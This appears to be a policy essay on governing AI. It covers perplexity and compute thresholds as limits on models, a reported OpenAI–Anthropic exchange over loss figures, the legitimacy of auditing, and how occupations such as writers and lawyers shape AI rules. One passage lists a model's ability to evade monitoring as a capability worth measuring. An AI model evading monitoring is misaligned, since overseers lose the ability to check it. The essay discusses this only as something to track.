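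Well-informed people's understanding of AI goes out of date too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in several countries were assuming that AI improves mainly through larger *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for example, applies to those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. But companies were already turning to other methods. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than the law's threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art.

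### A speed limit that few people can read

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure of pretraining as a basis for limits on AI: *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it tracks the progress behind most of AI's abilities. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to pass certain perplexity levels until they understood their models and could monitor them well enough.

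Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and, before each of four words, gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Two formulas then give its score:

- loss = the average of −ln(probability of the correct word) = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 2.08) / 4 = 1.21
- perplexity = e^loss = 3.4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

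Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls log-perplexity. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the example, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. A care worker would learn nothing from either pair of numbers about what AI can do in a care home. The models had to predict OpenAI's own code, so the measure is based on programmers' work.

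A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. They did say that society must decide how much smarter than people AI should become. In a commentary of the same title as OpenAI's piece, written for people who work in online education, Downes (2026) explained to readers that perplexity wasn't the search engine of that name, and took the proposal to mean "there are no limits".

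Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that made coding agents so much better. The table combines OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal scores for the same models, as Faisal reports them.

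| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026, in Chinese), Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game because a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Limits on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

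Comparing the losses of different companies' models is also hard, because models read text in pieces called tokens and each company divides text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(probability) add up to 12 for both. A model that divides the passage into 10 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that divides it into 15 has a loss of 0.8. Unless someone corrects for this, a rule that stops models with a loss below 1.0 would stop the second model and allow the first. Mowshowitz raises the same problem, though he still finds the measure highly useful.

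Kaplan would add three measures: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are close to what Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants people to watch. But a care worker can learn no more from a capability score of 149 than from a loss of 0.90. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does, so a rise from 127 to 137 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than one from 139 to 149.

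Few patients can read the statistics of a drug trial, but they can still take the drug because a regulator that doesn't sell it has checked the figures. The philosopher Williams argues that legitimacy shouldn't depend on standards that reasonable citizens will probably never be confident their rulers meet. A loss figure that only the AI company that owns it can verify is such a standard, especially since Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies. Placing outside auditors inside the companies, as Kaplan suggests, therefore matters more for legitimacy than choosing between loss and another number.

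The companies also have money at stake in the rules. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called some of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas a real improvement. He also noted that OpenAI executives support a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies, and that Brockman is the committee's biggest donor.

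An auditor could help citizens by publishing each model's results on named tasks next to its loss figure. The auditor would have to test each new model after training, because nobody has been able to predict which abilities appear at which loss.

### How occupations already take part

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. It won a contract under which AI output doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material. Studios can't make a writer use AI, and they must disclose if material they give a writer came from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees.

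These terms don't depend on how well AI writes. Rewriting a script usually pays less than writing an original one, so a studio might have been tempted to generate a poor draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The contract removes that temptation however good the draft is, so people who disagreed completely about AI's abilities could sign it.

The contract bound only the studios, not the AI companies that might train their models on scripts. In December 2024 the Guild publicly accused the studios of doing nothing while technology companies trained models on writers' work. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. Film and television actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves in November 2023, and video game performers began a strike over similar demands in July 2024 that lasted almost a year. The writers' contract ran only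 until 1 May 2026, so both sides had to revisit its terms after three years of improvement in AI.

Professional bodies usually work through rules of conduct. In July 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers they must understand the limits of AI tools and check their output. It also told lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they spend, which goes against their interest when AI makes them faster.

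Anyone can respond to a public consultation, but the people with the most to lose are the most likely to do so. The British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, drew more than 11,500 responses, many from people in creative work. Only about 3% of those who used the online form backed the government's preferred option, which would have let AI companies train on published work unless its owner objected. This result is poor evidence of public opinion, though it is good evidence of what writers and musicians want.

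An organised profession may protect itself in ways that harm other people. Suppose lawyers persuade a state to require a lawyer to check every letter AI drafts for a tenant facing eviction. Without the rule, 1,000 tenants use AI for free, and 900 get a sound letter and 100 a faulty one. With the rule, only the 200 who can afford a lawyer get a letter, of which 196 are sound and four faulty. The rule prevents 96 faulty letters but also 704 sound ones. It is worth having only if a faulty letter does more than about seven times (704/96) as much harm as a sound letter does good.

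Lawyers know best how much harm a faulty letter does, and they also earn the fee for checking it. The state should hear their evidence but have someone else count the faulty letters and speak for the tenants.

### Comparing remedies

Public testing by occupation would help determine who knows what AI can do. An independent body could run the same kind of blind-graded demonstration as an assembly, but on typical tasks from each occupation, and publish the results for each task. Three attempts at 20 tasks in each of 100 occupations would require 6,000 reviews, which would cost about $520,000 at GDPval's $86 a review. The body would need new tasks every time, since companies could train their models on the old ones.

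Sixty attempts per occupation would give only a rough picture. To be 95% confident that an agent gets at least 999 in 1,000 medicine orders right, a regulator would need to see about 3,000 orders in a row without a mistake. Small, broad tests can correct outdated impressions, but a decision to let agents order medicines unattended needs much larger ones, and neither kind of test covers physical care.

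Reserving seats on advisory bodies for particular occupations gives a say to people who will bear the effects, but there can't be a seat for every occupation. Even one seat for each of the 22 broad groups of civilian jobs in US statistics would leave surgeons and nurses sharing a member. If professional bodies or unions choose the members, the seats will tend to go to people already established in the field, who may want to keep cheaper competitors out. Occupational members would be most useful if they could write the test tasks and object in public, but not veto a rule. Patients, tenants and other customers should have seats too.

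The government could also state in each rule which tasks it assumes AI can or can't do. The care home law might include this sentence: "This licence is required because current agents make more than one error in 1,000 medicine orders." A care worker could understand that and tell the regulator if the orders in the test are unrealistic, and a programmer could challenge it with newer results. If agents passed the test twice in a row, the requirement would lapse unless the minister gave another reason for it.

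Stating the assumptions behind a rule would do more for legitimacy than seats alone, because people without a seat could check the rule against their own experience. But this depends on public tests, since the minister would otherwise have to rely on the error rate given by the company that sells the agent. Stating assumptions would also encourage lawmakers to say when a rule doesn't depend on capability at all. If residents want a person to be accountable for their medicines however accurate the agent is, the law should say so, and then no test result would make it lapse.
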